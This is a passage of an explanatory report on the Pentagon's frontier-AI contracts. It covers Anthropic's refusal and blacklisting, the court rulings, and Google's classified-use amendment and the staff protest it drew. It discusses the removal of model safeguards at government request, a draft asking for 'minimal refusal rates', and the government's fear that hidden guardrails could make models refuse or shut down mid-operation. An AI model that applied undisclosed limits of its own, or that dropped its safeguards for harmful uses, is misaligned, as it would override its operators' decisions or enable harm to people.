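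The Pentagon's answer is mostly reasonable for a prototype, whose purpose is to find out how well a model handles a military task. Nobody can know that before setting the model up to try. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental contracts might not need a full evaluation, but she thought these did because the Pentagon said they would address "critical national security challenges". However, the Pentagon can experiment on an important problem without relying on the results.

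Her argument about data is harder to dismiss. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a customer's material, and outsiders can sometimes recover that material from the model's answers. Sensitive material could therefore leak during the experiment, before anyone had finished assessing the risks. The danger was plausible because Anthropic had announced that it would fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data. The official promised to safeguard data but didn't explain how.

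The answer falls well short for operational use. The official named no standard for models to meet, no independent tester and no point at which a bad result would stop deployment. Khlaaf warned that even office tasks can feed into military decisions, so small errors build up. The Pentagon also moved quickly from trials to wide use, opening GenAI.mil to its whole workforce five months after the July awards. Gemini's security clearance for the portal covers data protection, not the accuracy of its answers.

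### What would the AI be used for?

Task & Purpose asked the Pentagon whether the contracts would involve control of live weapons or classified information. An official answered with wording close to that of the CDAO's announcement, which lists warfighting among the areas of work but doesn't describe any specific tasks.

The outlet saw a hint in the announcement's mention of Maven Smart System, which helps the military find targets. It seems to have misread that passage, in which the CDAO described a separate effort to give staff access to generative AI through systems they already used, including Maven. The passage shows that the Pentagon was putting such models into a targeting system in July 2025, but not that the four awards paid for it.

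In September, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had still not acknowledged any awards made under the four agreements, and that no contracting records for them were online. The claim about records is overstated, because the June and July notices had given the agreement numbers and opening sums. Neither notice describes any specific work.

### How little of this was about Google

The 2025 coverage mostly mentioned Google only as one of the four recipients. Warren called the xAI contract "uniquely troubling", and her press secretary told DefenseScoop that Warren had not written to the Pentagon about the other three companies. Reason criticized Anthropic and xAI, but mentioned Google's training method without criticizing it.

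Google's award drew little attention because Google had no recent scandal like Grok's and, unlike xAI, no owner who had just left the White House. That lack of attention is not evidence that the Pentagon had tested Gemini any better than the other models. Khlaaf's objections applied to all four companies' models, including her point that a company can change how its model behaves after the customer has adopted it. Her example was Grok, whose antisemitic posts she blamed on new instructions from xAI's own staff. On GenAI.mil, her objections applied to Gemini first, because it was on the portal months before Grok.

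## How was the agreement extended to classified work, and why was that disputed?

On 27 April 2026 Google amended its Pentagon contract so that the military could use its AI for classified work. The reported terms allow use for any lawful government purpose. They discourage mass surveillance of Americans and some autonomous weapons but do not appear to forbid either, and most of the objections from Google's staff and outside lawyers were about this. Two months earlier, Anthropic had refused to sign without firm bans, and the Pentagon had excluded it from military systems.

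### From Anthropic's refusal to Google's signature

Early in 2026 the Pentagon sought to amend the 2025 agreements to put the companies' models on its classified networks. In January Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but it insisted on banning the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to drop the bans. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

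On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The Pentagon then canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The canceled contracts presumably include Anthropic's own $200 million award. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude and kept using it in the meantime. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US commanders used Claude in the bombing of Iran after the ban, including to identify targets.

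Anthropic's competitors accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI signed on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and xAI reached a similar deal. Google signed on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Government. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google's agreement was probably the 27 April deal rather than a new one.

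Google described that deal as an amendment to its existing contract. The Intercept presents the classified deals as follow-ups to the 2025 prototype agreements, so the amended contract is most likely the one worth up to $200 million.

### The Pentagon's case

The government told the courts that it no longer trusted Anthropic. It feared that the company had built undisclosed guardrails into Claude to enforce what Lawfare summarized as its "private view of morality", and that these could endanger troops and civilians. A federal appeals court found this persuasive. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

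A commander can't easily plan around software if its maker may later object to part of the plan, but this is a better argument against hidden limits than against the bans Anthropic wanted. Both sides know about a ban written into a contract, and it doesn't make a model shut down in the middle of an operation. Anthropic wanted to ban use in autonomous weapons because it considers today's AI too unreliable for them, and use in domestic surveillance because it considers such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

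The Pentagon also wants to avoid depending on a single supplier. The Anthropic dispute illustrates this risk, because the military had to replace a model it was already using in operations. Having several suppliers also weakens each company's bargaining position. By the time Google signed, it knew the Pentagon could get similar models from OpenAI and xAI.

### Where the Anthropic cases stand

Hegseth used two different laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged him in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

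In late August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She found that officials wanted to make an example of the company and had no "articulable basis" for believing it would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with it.

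On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority called Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the broader penalties.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The prediction rests on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings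 that favored the executive branch.

If the September ruling survives, any supplier, including Google, will know that the Pentagon can exclude it for trying to tighten its terms later.

### What Google's terms would and would not bind

Google has confirmed that it amended the contract and that the Pentagon gets API access to its models, but it has not published the amendment. The more specific terms come from a source who spoke to The Information, the news outlet that broke the story. A second source confirmed the "all lawful use" part to Axios, according to *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes several clauses.

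The "any lawful government purpose" clause commits the Pentagon only to obeying the law, which it has to do anyway. The law also permits some of what critics fear most. Legal experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. If the Pentagon did break the law, Google would have grounds to object, but it might never learn how the military had used its models on a classified network.

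Under the clause quoted by Transformer, Google's AI is "not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States. The same applies to autonomous weapons, including systems that select targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" is weaker than "shall not" and places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Officials may still follow the clause as guidance, and Google could cite it in a complaint.

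Even with stronger verbs, the clause would accept autonomous weapons that have "appropriate" oversight, and the quoted text doesn't say who decides what is appropriate. The same condition can also be read as applying to surveillance, in which case the clause would accept even mass surveillance if it had such oversight.

The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, so Google can't use the contract to stop a legal mission it dislikes. The clause doesn't oblige Google to go along with an illegal mission, but Google would have to know about the mission before it could refuse to take part.

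**Safety filters.** Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. This may be the most important of the four terms, because a model's refusal can prevent misuse that the contract doesn't forbid. Bullock reads the clause as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use. The Pentagon's interest in such a clause is understandable, since safeguards can block military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. It is unclear from public reports whether Google only has to loosen the filters around a model or must also retrain the model.

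A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone, and was more worried about the precedent for later systems. Using such models to choose targets is a more immediate possibility, because that work can happen on a server far from the weapon.

Google's public position is similar to the clause on surveillance and weapons. A spokesperson told Axios that the company supports a "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. The statement describes Google's view and doesn't address Bullock's point about what the Pentagon has promised.

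### Did OpenAI get better terms?

OpenAI probably got better terms than Google, though the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, whereas Google agreed to change its own on request. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance, which Google's lacks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

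Bullock also cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other parts could undermine the assurances. The Intercept concluded that OpenAI's deal allows any use the government considers legal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI's amendment also provides for company engineers who can work inside military commands, including in combat theaters.

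One released OpenAI document called for models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. The Intercept reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both call it a draft, and that OpenAI says it rejected the wording.

The released Google papers can't settle the comparison, because they don't include the classified amendment.

### The protest inside Google

Google employees had been trying to prevent the deal since February. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, organized a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. About 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use. Hassabis passed it to policy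 staff, and by Turner's account nothing came of it before Google signed the deal.

Just before the signing, about 600 employees sent an open letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They saw no other way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with serious harm. Directors and vice presidents were among those who signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number of signatories later reached about a thousand.

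The secrecy of the deal made the anger worse. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly said Google would not give in to the Pentagon. Staff then learned about the signing from news stories. The closest Google came to an announcement was a note in an internal newsletter, in which Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, endorsed an emerging consensus on "lawful use of AI" but didn't mention a contract.

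In May, staff at DeepMind's London office sought recognition for two unions, which would represent around 1,000 people there. Fortune (2026) reported that they also wanted Google to restore its old pledge against weapons work. A DeepMind spokesperson said that the request was at a very early stage and that the company valued "constructive dialogue with employees".

Several people resigned between June and October, for reasons that overlap but are not identical:

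- René Mayrhofer, a Google director, left in June. He wrote that the current US government had repeatedly used "any lawful purpose" to cover violations of international law, according to Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).
- Turner explained his departure in July. He objected that Google had handed over its AI without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and he could not stay "in good conscience".
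- Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, also left. In April, Kirsch had dismissed the contract's safeguards as "meaningless weasel words" and said the deal violated Google's old motto, "don't be evil".
- Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not work for a company that was going to help kill people. She objected to Google's contract with Israel as well, and she no longer believed that its technology would benefit society overall.

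Dean left Google by early August. He had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, but Turner acknowledges that no public information links Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal.

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and planned to continue. It did not respond when Business Insider asked about Mayrhofer's resignation.

### Why this was not another Project Maven

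Employees had won a similar fight in 2018 over Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 3,000 employees signed a petition against the work and about a dozen resigned. Google defended it as a test on unclassified images, "for non-offensive uses only", but decided not to renew the contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

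Google removed that explicit pledge in February 2025, five months before its frontier AI award, but Hassabis has insisted that the company's AI principles "haven't changed", according to Turner. That is hard to accept on weapons, since the earlier principles contained a promise that the current ones lack. Google did withdraw from a drone-swarm contest, but doing so doesn't commit it to anything the way the pledge did.

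The 2026 protest was smaller, and workers had less power. A former employee who had quit over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists where people used to organize. Google had also fired more than two dozen employees in 2024 after protests over its contract with Israel. By 2026, OpenAI and xAI had already signed up, so a refusal by Google would not have kept frontier AI off the classified networks, and Anthropic's treatment showed that refusing might hurt the company.

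### Congress and the missing contract

Senator Warren asked for the contracts in July 2026. Any answer she received had not made Google's amendment public by September, when The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release it.

Congress has so far set no rules for these deals. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that in October a bipartisan group of senators proposed a bill to have the Pentagon create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Reporting could reveal more about how the military uses models such as Gemini, but voluntary guidance would leave the "should not" wording in Google's contract as weak as it is now.
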